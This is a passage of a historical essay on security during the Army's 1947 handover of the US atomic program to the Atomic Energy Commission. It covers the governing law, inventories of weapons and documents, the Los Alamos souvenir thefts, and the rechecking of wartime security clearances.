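# Security in the 1947 transfer of the US atomic program from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission

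## What the Army handed over, to whom and under what law

The Manhattan Engineer District, part of the US Army Corps of Engineers, built the first atomic bombs. From 1942 to the end of 1946 it ran the whole American atomic program: the plants that made bomb material, the laboratories that designed the weapons, and the secrecy around both. At midnight on 31 December 1946 the Army transferred nearly all of this to the Atomic Energy Commission, a new agency under five civilians. Two months earlier, President Harry Truman had told reporters that no activity mattered more to the country's security than the atomic program, and that the Commission would take over an organisation as big as the largest American businesses (Truman Library, 1946).

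The Army handed the Commission custody, meaning physical possession of a thing and the power to decide who may reach it. Custody of plants and metal depends largely on fences, locks and access lists. Thousands of people also knew designs and methods, and custody of that knowledge depends on deciding whom to trust and what they may tell others.

### The Army's program and its secrecy

The Office of Scientific Research and Development, a civilian wartime agency under the engineer Vannevar Bush, ran uranium research until the Army took responsibility for it in June 1942. Colonel James C. Marshall set up the Manhattan District on 13 August, according to the Nuclear Museum. Progress was slow, and on 17 September the Army put Leslie R. Groves, an engineer officer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the entire effort (Gosling 1999, *The Manhattan Project*). Groves stayed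 in command until the end. Under him, Kenneth D. Nichols, once Marshall's deputy, became district engineer, the head of the Manhattan District.

Groves did not invent most of the strict security he became famous for. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the secrecy rules, physicists began it when Leo Szilard and others withheld papers on fission in 1940, before the United States was at war and without any government order. Bush's civilian committee then adopted compartmentalization, the rule that each person receives only the secret information his own task requires, partly to convince the Army and Navy that professors could keep secrets. The committee's secretary later thought such a rigid version had been unnecessary. The Army expanded this system in 1942 and extended it to the employees of companies and universities. Groves told senators in February 1946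 that all his security measures were based on written instructions from President Roosevelt.

The commissioners noted in their first report, Lilienthal, Bacher and colleagues (1947), *Report to the Congress by the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, that the Manhattan District had operated largely on the President's wartime powers. With the war over, a permanent program therefore needed its own law.

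### Why Congress chose civilian control

The first bill was the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department preferred. Groves, Bush and James B. Conant, the president of Harvard, testified on it in October 1945. Critics read it as a way of keeping soldiers in charge. Its secrecy clauses frightened many scientists because a breach of security could bring ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The bill stalled, and Brien McMahon, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, proposed a rival bill that gave the program to a civilian commission.

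Supporters of McMahon's bill believed that permanent military control of so large a part of science and industry was foreign to American traditions. They also expected atomic energy to have uses in medicine, research and power that an army had no reason to pursue. Groves and others worried about the weapons, and Gosling records that Groves objected to leaving finished bombs in civilian hands. The final law reflects both concerns in its opening section, which lists public welfare, living standards, free competition and world peace as aims but makes them all subject to the "paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security".

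A spy case pushed the senators toward stricter secrecy while the bill was still in committee. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected in September 1945 with evidence of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The affair became public in February 1946, and a Canadian royal commission investigated it until August. One of the spies was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the atomic program. McMahon had titled his bill's section on information "Dissemination of Information". The senators renamed it "Control of Information" and built it around a new legal class of secret. The Canadian news made a mild secrecy section very hard to defend, but it was probably not the only cause of the change, since two Republican senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Eugene Millikin, were rewriting major parts of the bill anyway and wanted the armed services to have a formal voice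 in the program.

The Senate passed the bill on 1 June and the House on 20 July, by 265 votes to 79. Both houses agreed on a compromise text on 26 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. The new civilian law allowed the death penalty for spying, although scientists had objected to a ten-year sentence in the Army's bill.

### The Atomic Energy Act in outline

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the Commission the sole owner of all fissionable material in the country and of every plant that could make it, apart from research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. The Act defines fissionable material as plutonium, enriched uranium and any other material able to release substantial energy through a chain reaction. The companies and universities that ran the government's plants and laboratories under contract could continue to do so. The President had to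 set the amount of fissionable material to be made each year, and no one could build bombs without his consent, which he had to renew at least annually.

Five commissioners, appointed by the President with the Senate's approval, headed the agency, with a general manager under them. The armed services dealt with the Commission through a Military Liaison Committee of officers. Congress oversaw the Commission through a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, drawn from both houses, which the Commission had to keep "fully and currently informed".

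Section 10 of the 1946 Act contains the secrecy rules. Restricted Data means all data on three subjects: the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to produce power. The only exception is data that the Commission decides it can publish without harming the common defense and security. Because the definition depends on subject matter, information is restricted even if no official has stamped it. A new idea about bomb design is Restricted Data from the start and remains so until the Commission releases it. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, no other American statute is known to have set up a program to restrict the spread of information, apart from the 1954 Act that replaced the 1946 Act.

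The penalties depended on the offender's intent or knowledge. Someone who passed on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation faced up to twenty years in prison and a $20,000 fine. A jury could recommend death or life imprisonment, but only if the offender intended to injure the United States. Someone who only had reason to believe the data would be used in these ways faced up to ten years and $10,000. The FBI was to investigate all violations, and only the Attorney General could order a prosecution. Section 10 also required the FBI to investigate everyone with access, though people the Manhattan District had already admitted could keep working in the meantime.

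### Forty-eight days

Truman took almost three months to find his commissioners. On 28 October 1946 he named David E. Lilienthal chairman. Lilienthal was a lawyer who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power and dam-building agency. Robert F. Bacher, a Cornell nuclear physicist and former division head at Los Alamos, was the only scientist among the five. *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), says he accepted because he thought the Commission would otherwise have no scientist. Lewis L. Strauss was a Republican financier who had become an admiral in the naval reserve. The other two were Sumner T. Pike, a businessman, and William W. Waymack, a newspaper editor.

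All five commissioners met Groves, Secretary of War Robert Patterson and General Eisenhower on the day of their appointment. Patterson agreed that the Army would keep running the program while they learned how it worked, but urged them to take over as soon as they could. Truman was in less of a hurry and told reporters that an orderly transfer "may well extend over a period of months".

The commissioners first had to leave their existing jobs, because the Act forbade them any other employment. On 12 November they set off with Nichols for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the Manhattan District's headquarters, and they held their first formal meeting on the 13th, 48 days before the takeover. They spent about two weeks touring installations, and during December they worked out the details of transferring property, money, staff and contracts. Carroll L. Wilson, who was 36 and had been an assistant to Bush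 during the war, became general manager on 30 December, one day before the takeover.

None of these people had the Senate's approval yet, so they spent the Commission's first weeks running the program while awaiting confirmation. Truman had appointed them while the Senate was in recess, and hearings on the appointments opened only on 27 January 1947. By then Republicans controlled Congress, and Bourke B. Hickenlooper, an Iowa senator who had helped to draft the Act, chaired the Joint Committee.

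### What changed hands

The Manhattan District directly employed more than 5,000 soldiers and civilians. Its contractors, which were companies and universities, employed more than 50,000, or roughly ten of every eleven people in the program. Lilienthal and colleagues listed eight principal installations.

| Installation | Work at the time of the transfer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton Engineer Works, Oak Ridge, Tennessee (59,000 acres) | Separating uranium-235, the form of uranium used in bombs, in a gaseous diffusion plant and an electromagnetic plant; a third plant stood idle | Carbide & Carbon Chemicals; Tennessee Eastman |
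| Clinton Laboratories, also at Oak Ridge | General nuclear research | Monsanto Chemical |
| Hanford Engineer Works, Washington (nearly 400,000 acres) | Making plutonium | General Electric |
| Los Alamos Laboratory, New Mexico (45,000 acres) | Research, mainly on weapons | University of California |
| Argonne National Laboratory, Chicago | Research, as successor to the wartime Metallurgical Laboratory | University of Chicago |
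| Radiation Laboratory, Berkeley, California | Research, largely in buildings that the government did not own | University of California |
| Brookhaven National Laboratory, Long Island | Under construction, for general atomic research | Associated Universities |
| Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory, Schenectady, New York | Under construction, for research on atomic power | General Electric |
| Dayton Engineer Works, Ohio | Under construction, for research and development | Monsanto Chemical |

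There were also many research contracts with universities, companies and other government agencies. The commissioners' list omits one important site, Sandia Base in Albuquerque. According to Gosling, the Army had moved weapons assembly there after the war, and the commissioners had agreed with the services that essentially military operations should stay under military control.

Much of the rest was in decline. Hewlett and Duncan describe the establishment of early 1947 as little more than the remnants of the organisation that had made the first bombs. Groves had closed one of Hanford's two chemical separation areas in 1945. Y-12's *Preliminary steps to the Atomic Energy Commission*, an account from the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, reports that staff spent most of 1946 putting the separation machines on standby. Groves told the commissioners in December that better processes would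 allow further cuts at one of the Oak Ridge plants. They agreed after studying a report by Nichols, so one of their first decisions about production relied on information from the people they were replacing.

Truman withdrew $506 million from the War Department's accounts for the project and gave $5 million to the FBI and $501 million to the Commission. Nearly $264 million of the Commission's share went at once to cover contracts and other obligations it had inherited. The commissioners relied largely on the Manhattan District's estimates for their first budget request, and at the end of January they were still taking advice on whom to appoint as comptroller.

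### Executive Order 9816

Truman carried out the transfer through *Executive Order 9816* (1946), published by the Office of the Federal Register. The order is ten paragraphs long and deals with property in two parts.

The order first covers what Congress had already said must be transferred to the Commission: all fissionable material, all atomic weapons and their parts, all plants and equipment, and all technical information, including drawings and patent applications. It contains no procedure for the Army to withhold any of this.

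The second part covers everything else that the Manhattan District owned or held, including its records. This too was all presumed to transfer, but the Secretary of War could ask in writing to keep specific items. The Commission would then examine the facts, and if it agreed, the Army kept them. If it did not, the President decided. The Army thus had to justify each thing it wanted to keep, which favoured the Commission. But a commissioner who had first seen the installations in November had little means of noticing a file that nobody had mentioned.

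Truman's order required every government agency holding atomic property to give the Commission a report, an accounting and an inventory of it. The agency and the Commission were to agree on the form and amount of detail, and the Director of the Bureau of the Budget would settle any dispute. But the order set no deadline and did not require the inventory to be finished before the transfer. The Commission became legally responsible for the stock at midnight whether or not it had seen an inventory, and its later request for a full one failed.

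The order transferred civilian employees to the Commission unless the Commission and the Secretary of War agreed to exclude someone. Officers and enlisted men stayed on loan for periods that the two would negotiate, and this was not to harm their military careers. Other agencies had to continue the services they had been giving the Manhattan District until either side gave thirty days' notice.

### Keeping the Army's rules and the Army's people

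The commissioners reported that they had kept the Manhattan District's security measures "in full force". They told everyone who transferred to go on working exactly as before. Nichols became acting deputy general manager, and Groves agreed to serve as a consultant. The commissioners hired Thomas O. Jones, formerly the Army's security officer at Los Alamos, as the general manager's special assistant for security. They also brought in Frank J. Wilson, who had headed the Secret Service until the day of the transfer, to advise on security policy.

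The best argument for this was that seven weeks left very little time to design a security system for more than 55,000 people. A thief or spy could have exploited any gap between the old rules and the new. The people who knew what needed protecting, and where it was, worked for the Army. Production also had to continue without a break, as both Truman and Patterson had insisted.

Lilienthal also had a political reason to keep the Army's rules. According to Hewlett and Duncan, senators at the January hearings pressed him on how often he consulted the military, and he grew tired of hints that the bomb's secrets had been safer with the Army. He answered that the Smyth report, an official account of the project that the Army had released soon after Hiroshima, was a serious breach of security that the Army's own leaders had authorised. He could hardly have made that argument if he had spent his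 first month loosening the Army's rules.

There were also good reasons to start fresh. The measures dated from the war and rested on a wartime president's authority, and the Canadian affair had shown that a spy could get inside the wartime program. If the Army had cleared the wrong people or miscounted its material, keeping its system would preserve those errors, and the Commission would be responsible for them from 1 January. Jones was also poorly placed to judge the old arrangements at Los Alamos, because he had run security there himself.

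On balance, the commissioners seem to have been right to change nothing on the first day, because replacing the guards and the rules in December would have been reckless. But they could have kept every rule in force while sending people with no stake in the old system to test it on a fixed timetable. Lilienthal and colleagues told Congress only that the adequacy of the measures was "under consideration", and gave no date for finishing.

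Keeping on the old staff also preserved less of their knowledge than the list of appointments suggests. The commissioners' report of 30 January lists Groves as a consultant. Three days earlier, Vandenberg had asked Lilienthal how often he consulted Groves, and Lilienthal admitted that he had not met him since the day of the transfer.

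## Counting the weapons, material and documents received

The commissioners depended on the Army for their security rules, many of their staff, and a list of what they were about to own. Late in 1946 they asked the Manhattan District for complete inventories of all its property, including its classified papers. The Army replied that it had no comprehensive inventory and could not complete one before the takeover. The Commission reluctantly accepted inventories of only the weapons and the fissionable material.

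Hewlett and Duncan take this account from a statement that Lilienthal read to the Joint Committee on 22 July 1947. He was answering complaints about lax security, so he had a motive to stress that he had asked for more than the Army gave him. But the Army's excuse was probably genuine, since the Commission itself still had only a partial inventory of its documents almost seven months after the takeover.

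### What the Commission settled for

Weapons and fissionable material were the obvious things to count first, because there were few weapons, most of the material was in a handful of places, and another country could have used stolen plutonium directly. The documents, however, were spread across every plant, laboratory and office in the program. In July 1947 the work still involved more than 100 contractors and several hundred subcontractors, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Second Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1947).

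Lilienthal later spoke of millions of documents. If there were only two million, and a clerk could find, identify and list 200 a day, the count would have taken 10,000 days of work, or more than 200 clerks working every day of the 48 between the Commission's first formal meeting and the takeover. The Army's rule of compartmentalization would have made the count harder still. Each office could list its own papers without breaking the rule, but someone would then have had to combine the lists into a single index to every secret in the program, which would have been a valuable target for spies.

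The Commission could have repeated the request in January and taken a refusal to the Bureau of the Budget, because Truman's transfer order, as the Office of the Federal Register printed it, expressly covered records. Lilienthal's July statement, as Hewlett and Duncan summarise it, does not suggest that the commissioners did so.

They assumed instead that the Manhattan District's procedures for protecting documents worked. The Commission's staff discovered only after some months that partial inventories of classified documents did exist, and that some of the listed documents were missing. The Army may have been truthful in saying that it had no comprehensive inventory. But a commissioner who asked in December which lists the Army did have, and which offices held them, might have learned about the gaps before accepting responsibility for them.

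### The weapon stockpile

Counting the bombs was complicated because atomic bombs were not yet standardized in January 1947. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Third Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1948) calls the wartime weapons "literally laboratory products". The scientists who conceived them had also largely built and assembled them at Los Alamos. A year after the takeover, the Commission was still working towards standard designs for the parts and standard instructions for storing and handling them. An inventory of weapons was therefore mostly a list of components, and working out how many working bombs they would make required some knowledge of the design.

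Bacher was the only commissioner with that knowledge. He had directed the bomb physics division at Los Alamos in 1944 and 1945 and helped oversee the design of the plutonium bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert Bacher's Interview*. But he had been away from Los Alamos for a year. Caltech's oral history *Robert F. Bacher* places him back at Cornell in January 1946, so he knew the wartime weapon better than what had happened to the stock since.

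By the end of March 1947 the Commission had formed a bleak view of the stockpile, and in April it warned Truman that the supply of atomic weapons did not meet the country's security requirements. By a later estimate, there were probably enough parts for seven bombs, none of which was fully assembled.

The problem was thus a small and unready stock, not theft. An accurate list of components would have confirmed that the Army had handed over what it said it had, but would not have shown how soon the country could use a bomb. That mattered at least as much to a President whose defence plans rested on the weapon, and the Commission could find out only by having competent people inspect the parts and ask who could still assemble them. Counting the material posed a separate difficulty because it had to be measured, and a dispute over such measurements at Argonne became a national scandal in 1949.

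Very few people could check the figures. In January 1949 McMahon, who had sat on the Joint Committee since it began and had just become its chairman, said publicly that he did not know how many bombs the country had or how fast it was making more. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reproduces his remarks. He added that the United States had never before attempted such secrecy about production in peacetime, though he had not decided whether the government should publish the number. The government had good reasons to hide the small size of the stockpile from the Soviet Union, but the secrecy also meant that only the few officials with access to the count could have found an error in it, whether the Army's or the Commission's.

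### How documents came to be missing

The Commission's trouble accounting for its documents became public in the summer of 1947, during a press campaign to return the program to the Army. On 9 July the *New York Sun* reported a theft of highly secret atomic bomb data from Oak Ridge. Lilienthal replied that nothing important had been taken, which left open whether anything had. Oak Ridge alone held hundreds of thousands of classified documents, and nobody could confirm that all of them were in place. Without an inventory, the Commission had no way to disprove a false report of theft.

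The fullest explanation came in the closed session with the Joint Committee on 22 July. The Commission held millions of documents but had only a partial inventory of them. Many offices had destroyed papers during the war without recording it, so thousands of documents that had presumably been burned remained technically unaccounted for. Papers were missing at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Chicago. Lilienthal said there was no evidence that anyone had removed any of them illegally, except in one known case at Los Alamos.

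Some of the unaccounted-for documents dated from after 1 January 1947, which weakens the claim that the Commission had merely inherited the problem. Its staff had kept the Army's rules, as the commissioners had ordered, and those rules had continued to produce the same gaps. Nobody could have accounted for every sheet at every moment with so many papers passing through so many hands. But the Commission could have required a signed record each time somebody destroyed a secret paper, even without a complete inventory of the older files.

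A missing document, in this sense, is the result of a subtraction:

missing = documents listed as made or received − documents found − documents with a record of destruction or transfer

The number of missing documents does not show what happened to them. Suppose a file room has logged 1,000 secret reports, and a clerk finds 940 of them, along with certificates for the destruction of 20 more. That leaves 40 missing. The clerk would get the same figure if an officer had burned all 40 in 1945 without filling in the forms, or if he had burned 39 and the last was in a former soldier's desk. The figure would also be 40 if all the missing reports were in the wrong cabinet, or if another laboratory had borrowed them and nobody had kept the receipt.

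The figure can also understate what was lost. It would not change if the soldier took a spare copy that no one had logged, photographed a report and put it back, or memorised it. A file room can therefore lose secrets even when its records are perfect, and thousands of gaps in the records do not necessarily mean that any secrets were lost.

So Lilienthal's assurance was weaker than it sounded. He had no evidence of further thefts, but records this poor would have yielded little evidence even if more thefts had occurred. A larger count alone would not have solved this, because an investigator needs evidence beyond a shortfall, such as a witness, a signature for the last loan of a document, or the document itself in the wrong hands. The one case that Lilienthal excepted began with such a lead.

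### Von der Luft and Wallis

In March 1946, while the Army still ran Los Alamos, two sergeants there, Alexander von der Luft and Ernest Wallis, took away highly classified material about the bomb as souvenirs. The Army had checked both men carefully before sending them there in 1944, according to TIME's *Atomic Souvenirs*. Von der Luft had interrupted a chemical engineering course at Princeton to enlist, and Wallis had been a commercial photographer.

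Nobody seems to have noticed the theft for more than a year. On 30 April 1947 the FBI told Jones, the Commission's security chief, that it had received a tip that documents were missing at Los Alamos. Staff then checked the files, confirmed the loss and identified the two former sergeants. The records were good enough to confirm a theft once somebody knew where to look, but no routine check had found it during the Army's last nine months or the Commission's first four.

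Von der Luft, by then back at Princeton, helped the FBI recover the papers. *Theft of Atomic Secrets*, a July 1947 news agency report, gives the quantities from a statement by FBI director J. Edgar Hoover. Agents found about 300 pages of notes and other documents marked secret in von der Luft's room, and a folder of highly confidential data on the bomb in his family's cemetery vault. They also seized about 200 photographs and negatives of the bomb at various stages and of the test explosion from Wallis's studio in Chicago. Commission experts found that many of these pictures were classified. The FBI found no link between either man and foreign agents.

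Lilienthal did not learn that his security division had received the recovered weapon information until the evening of 5 June, 36 days after the FBI had spoken to Jones. He told the Joint Committee on 17 June, stressing that the theft had taken place in a military installation under Army control, before the Commission existed. That was true, and a fair answer to anyone who blamed the Commission for the theft, but it did not explain why the head of the agency, who had a legal duty to keep the Joint Committee informed, had not heard about it for five weeks.

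The public learned of the Los Alamos theft by accident. To deny the *Sun*'s story about Oak Ridge, Hickenlooper had to explain that documents had been stolen from Los Alamos and that the government had recovered them without any danger to security. By the next day, unfriendly newspapers were reporting two thefts of atomic secrets instead of one. The two men were still free more than two months after the tip, and on 11 July Lilienthal heard that von der Luft had gone to Canada. The arrests followed in mid-July.

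The prosecutors could not charge the men under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress had passed months after the thefts, so they had to use general laws against removing government records and property. Herbert Marks, the Commission's general counsel, also spent a long time with the Department of Justice working out whether it could try the case without revealing secret weapon information. A department spokesman told reporters that an open trial might force the government to disclose what it had spent millions to hide. Senator Homer Ferguson, a Michigan Republican, and some of his colleagues laughed at this and demanded immediate prosecution.

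The worry was reasonable, since a court normally has to know what a defendant took to judge how serious the theft was. Von der Luft's guilty plea on 21 August 1947 spared the government that problem, and he received four years' probation. A grand jury in Albuquerque had indicted Wallis on 24 July, and in April 1948 a federal court in Chicago gave him a suspended sentence of a year and a day.

### More souvenirs

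Lilienthal's statement that only the von der Luft and Wallis documents had been removed illegally was soon out of date. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, lists four more enlisted men whom the government charged over classified photographs from Los Alamos, and another who had taken plutonium.

| Man | What he took or copied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
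| Von der Luft | Highly classified documents | Pleaded guilty; four years' probation, August 1947 |
| Kivi | Highly classified photographs | Pleaded guilty; 18 months in prison, October 1947 |
| Paporello | Classified photographs | Pleaded not guilty; six months in prison and $500 in fines, March 1948 |
| Thompson | Classified negatives and photographs | Pleaded not guilty; $250 in fines, March 1948 |
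| Michaels | Photographs he made from classified negatives that Wallis held | Charges dismissed, April 1948 |
| Wallis | Classified negatives of official photographs | Suspended sentence of a year and a day, April 1948 |
| Simons | A vial of plutonium and some samples of uranium | Pleaded guilty; 18 months in prison, November 1950 |

While investigating Wallis and Kivi, the FBI learned that Thompson also had photographs and negatives. Michaels had made pictures for his own use from Wallis's negatives, and a clerk counting the originals could not have detected those copies. The government never alleged that any of these men worked for a foreign power or meant to pass secrets to one.

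That makes the cases less alarming as espionage but more so as a test of the wartime controls. Several of these men, who were not trained agents and apparently acted out of vanity or sentiment, took secret pictures out of one of the most closely guarded places in the country, and the authorities charged none of them until the summer of 1947 or later. Someone with a serious purpose would presumably have taken more care. These cases do not show that large numbers of other documents had gone to spies, but the Commission could not safely rule that out just because no such cases were known.

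Sanford Simons's case is the most uncomfortable of the seven because it involves fissionable material, one of the two things for which the Commission had insisted on an inventory. Simons, a metallurgist, served at Los Alamos as an enlisted man from August 1944 and stayed on as a civilian until July 1946. He took a glass vial containing a small plutonium sample. The FBI arrested him on 22 August 1950, when he was studying the upper atmosphere at Denver University under an Air Force contract. He had buried the vial under his house because he was afraid one of his children might touch it. He told the authorities that he had always liked to collect mineral samples.

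He also said that the FBI had come to his home two years earlier and removed some uranium he had taken from Los Alamos for the same reason. If so, the government knew in 1948 that he had taken nuclear material, but the plutonium stayed under the house until 1950. His lawyer attributed the thefts to curiosity, and the judge answered that Simons had known better.

Simons had also left Los Alamos before the Atomic Energy Act became law, but prosecutors could charge him under it with possessing fissionable material because he still had the material after the Act took effect. The amount was too small to make a bomb. But he had it at home when the Army transferred its inventory of fissionable material, which shows that an inventory could account for most of the stock and still miss a theft of this size.

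### Teeple and Sheehy at Oak Ridge

On 5 June 1947 Hickenlooper learned that *Liberty* magazine was about to publish an article attacking security at Oak Ridge. It was by J. Parnell Thomas, a congressman who wanted the Army to take the program back. Hickenlooper decided to send two investigators of his own, David S. Teeple and William Sheehy, to check Thomas's claims rather than rely on the Commission's word.

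They found too few guards, and dilapidated wartime fences and control posts that needed replacing, but not the glaring failures that Thomas had described. They criticized the Clinton Laboratories most harshly, judging the shabby buildings a fire hazard, the security facilities inadequate and morale low. They also concluded that the laboratories should dismiss about fifteen employees for security reasons.

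Lilienthal admitted that Oak Ridge needed improvements and again said that the Commission had inherited the deficiencies from Groves. This is convincing for the fences and buildings, since the Army had put them up in a hurry for a wartime project and the Commission had not yet found a permanent manager for Oak Ridge. It explains less well why two congressional investigators had to point out the problems. A worn-out fence is much easier to find than a missing report, and the commissioners had toured the installations the previous November. They could have had a list of visible defects, with repair costs and dates, by the time they took over.

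Teeple and Sheehy could see for themselves that a guard post was falling down, but their view of the fifteen employees rested on a judgement about what was in people's files. The Commission was already struggling with such judgements, because the law required the FBI to investigate everyone the Army had cleared.

Thomas himself had visited Oak Ridge in February 1947 with an investigator from the House Un-American Activities Committee, and had apparently obtained information from the files of employees whom the Commission was finding it hard to clear. Walter J. Williams, who was running Oak Ridge in the absence of a manager, never had time to trace exactly how. More guards would not have prevented this kind of leak, and a later count of the files could miss it, because nobody had to remove a document. Lilienthal instead changed the rule on visits so that members of Congress needed clearance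 from Washington and could not bring anyone in with them.

Wilson, the general manager, responded to the June troubles by quickly appointing Bernard W. Menke as security director at Oak Ridge, with instructions to tighten security. Menke was a former Manhattan District security officer, so the Commission was again hiring from the organisation whose work it was criticising. It may have had little choice, because nobody it considered qualified had been willing to become director of security at headquarters. By early 1948 the Commission could report special guard forces, new security equipment and better control of classified material.

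### Whether to wait for a full count

The commissioners could have refused to take over until the Army had counted everything. Truman had said in October that an orderly transfer might take months, so a delay would not have defied him. The Army's clerks knew the files better than any newcomer would. The Army also had to answer for anything missing while it still held the property, and it had much less reason to find out what was missing once the transfer was complete.

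The delay would probably have been long, though, and the result disappointing. Officers had destroyed documents without recording it, and the Army could not have reconstructed those records later. A full count in the winter of 1946 would have produced a list with thousands of gaps, including von der Luft's papers. The files at Los Alamos were good enough to confirm his theft after the FBI's tip, so a count might have led someone to him a few months earlier. But without a tip, an investigator would have had to pick those papers out from all the documents that someone had burned, lent or misfiled.

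Waiting would also have harmed the program. The Atomic Energy Commission later wrote of "administrative and physical erosion" during the period of uncertainty after the war, and more months under the departing Army would hardly have stopped it. The weapon stock was small and unassembled, and the Commission could not start rebuilding production until it had authority over the plants. For these reasons, the decisions to take over on 1 January and to put weapons and fissionable material first look right.

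The commissioners can be criticized for treating the choice as one between a complete count of the documents and almost no count. They could have taken over on time and begun with the most dangerous papers, the weapon designs at Los Alamos, which a small team of cleared people might have checked within weeks. They could also have asked the Army for a signed statement of what it had not counted, and ordered that from 1 January nobody was to destroy or lend a secret document without recording it. These steps would not have recovered papers that were already gone, but they would have given the Commission a reliable starting date for its own records. It could then have established whether a document found missing in July had disappeared under the Army or under the Commission, which nobody could do for most of the missing papers.

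## Rechecking the people the Army had cleared

On 1 January 1947 the Commission took over tens of thousands of workers whom the Manhattan District had cleared. The Atomic Energy Act required the FBI to investigate everyone with access to Restricted Data. Many of these workers had designed the weapons or ran the plants, so the Commission had to keep them working while the FBI investigated them.

### How the Army cleared people

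The government had no uniform rule for security investigations during the war. Hewlett and Duncan write that it left the criteria for clearance to commanders such as Groves and to the directors of other sensitive agencies.

The Army also did much of the investigating, because an agreement with the Navy and the FBI made military intelligence responsible for civilians working under military control. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history from the National Counterintelligence Center, describes how the Manhattan District built its own investigative staff. At first Major John Lansdale, a lawyer in civilian life, ran a small group inside military intelligence that answered to Groves. When the War Department decided to hand this work to its regional commands starting in January 1944, Groves moved Lansdale's group into the Manhattan District instead. The District then drew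 another 25 officers and 137 enlisted men from the Army's counterintelligence pool.

A force of that size could not investigate everyone in depth. Most employees went through a routine clearance, and investigators checked further only if this suggested a risk or produced too little information. Scientists and technicians who had recently come from abroad were typical cases. Some had come from countries under Axis control, where American investigators could hardly question former neighbours or employers.

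Because skilled people were scarce, the project's leaders had decided early on to weigh the risk that someone posed against what he could contribute to the bomb, so an unfavourable report did not by itself disqualify him. Groves recalled that completing the bomb was the overriding consideration in every security decision, including clearances.

This discretion also kept people out. The Nuclear Museum reports that several Berkeley physicists, including David Bohm, could not get clearances because of their union organising and Communist Party activity. Joseph Weinberg, another Berkeley physicist, could not get one either, even though J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had insisted on having him.

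The Army's clearance system suited wartime because it was fast and left the hard decisions to Groves, who knew what the project needed. But it served the Commission poorly, because a clearance alone did not show why it had been granted. Investigators might have looked and found nothing, they might have barely looked, or they might have found something serious and Groves had accepted the risk.

### Groves's letter

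On 14 November 1946, the day after the Commission's first formal meeting, Groves warned Lilienthal in a letter that he had cleared certain people despite evidence that raised "considerable doubt as to their character, associations, and absolute loyalty". *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) prints the letter in full.

He gave two reasons. Most of these people had scientific or technical knowledge that the project could not do without. In some other cases, the Army did not have time to investigate people fully before they started work, and the derogatory information turned up afterwards.

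Groves wrote to Lilienthal that he saw no reason why the people with derogatory information against them "cannot be eliminated", now that the Commission existed and the FBI had a legal duty to investigate. But he formally recommended only that Lilienthal give the problem "the most careful consideration". The letter did not name the people or estimate their number. Groves wrote that the FBI knew of everyone concerned who was still employed on the project.

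Wellerstein makes an informed guess that Groves had in mind people such as the physicists Leo Szilard, Philip Morrison, and Frank Oppenheimer, Robert's younger brother. Robert himself was apparently not among them.

Lilienthal replied that Groves had kept many of these people on long after Hiroshima, so he evidently had not thought them a critical hazard. Groves answered that he could not simply dismiss them and that removing people was slow. Lilienthal had a point, because by November 1946 the war had been over for fifteen months and wartime urgency had long since stopped being an excuse. But a slow dismissal process would explain why some of them were still there, and Groves's earlier silence did not reduce any risk they posed.

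The new law did not make dismissals easy either, because Section 12 of the Act required the Commission to provide an administrative review whenever it decided to dismiss an employee. Groves's letter mentioned the FBI's new duty to investigate, which could help to remove people, but not the review that could protect them.

In Wellerstein's reading, each official was building a paper trail to leave the other responsible if one of these people turned out to be a spy. In 1954, Groves denied that he had been trying to protect himself. He said he had put the warning in writing to force Lilienthal to act, because Lilienthal wanted no advice from him and would take a written record more seriously. Groves could have had both motives, and the letter would probably have looked much the same with either one.

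The warning was honest and useful, but the Commission needed more detail. The Army could have given it a secret list showing what investigators had found about each person, why Groves had accepted the risk, and which secrets the person could reach. The Commission could then have started with the people who had the worst records and the most sensitive jobs. Groves may have had a fair reason for keeping names out of a letter, since every extra copy of an allegation can do more damage to someone who may be innocent. But restricting the list to a few readers could have limited that damage, and the Commission could still have asked Groves or the FBI for one.

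### The rules in the Act

The law that the U.S. Congress passed in 1946 treated contractors' employees, the Commission's own employees and people inherited from the Army differently.

| Person | What had to happen first | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Someone working for a contractor or licensee | The FBI had to investigate and report, and the Commission had to decide that giving the person access to Restricted Data would "not endanger the common defense or security" | None for emergencies |
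| Someone joining the Commission's own staff | The FBI had to investigate and report | The Commission could hire the person earlier "in case of emergency" |
| Someone to whom the Manhattan District had given access, or whom it had employed | Nothing | The person could keep the access or the job for as long as the new investigation and decision took |

In the first two cases the FBI had to report on the person's "character, associations, and loyalty". The Act did not define these words, specify how much weight each should carry, or require a finding on whether the person had committed a crime. The Commission had to use reports about a person's past to judge what he might do in future.

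Without the transitional clause, which covers the people in the last row, the Commission would have had to choose between breaking the law and closing Los Alamos, Hanford and Oak Ridge until the FBI caught up. But the clause also left every doubtful decision by the Army in force until somebody reviewed it. It set no deadline and did not require the Commission to start with the most worrying cases. Congress could have set a limit of, say, one year for people with access to weapon designs and a longer one for everyone else.

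The emergency exception appears only in the rule about the Commission's own employees. Read literally, the Act allowed the Commission to hire an urgently needed accountant before the FBI reported, but General Electric had to wait for the FBI's report before showing a new engineer at Hanford any Restricted Data. Yet by 1949 contractors had a standard procedure for submitting their recruits for emergency clearance. The Commission may have had a legal argument for this, but the Act's wording gives it little support.

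### From questionnaire to decision

William Uanna, who had been the Army's security officer at Oak Ridge, ran the Commission's clearance program and developed the criteria for its full clearance, known as "Q".

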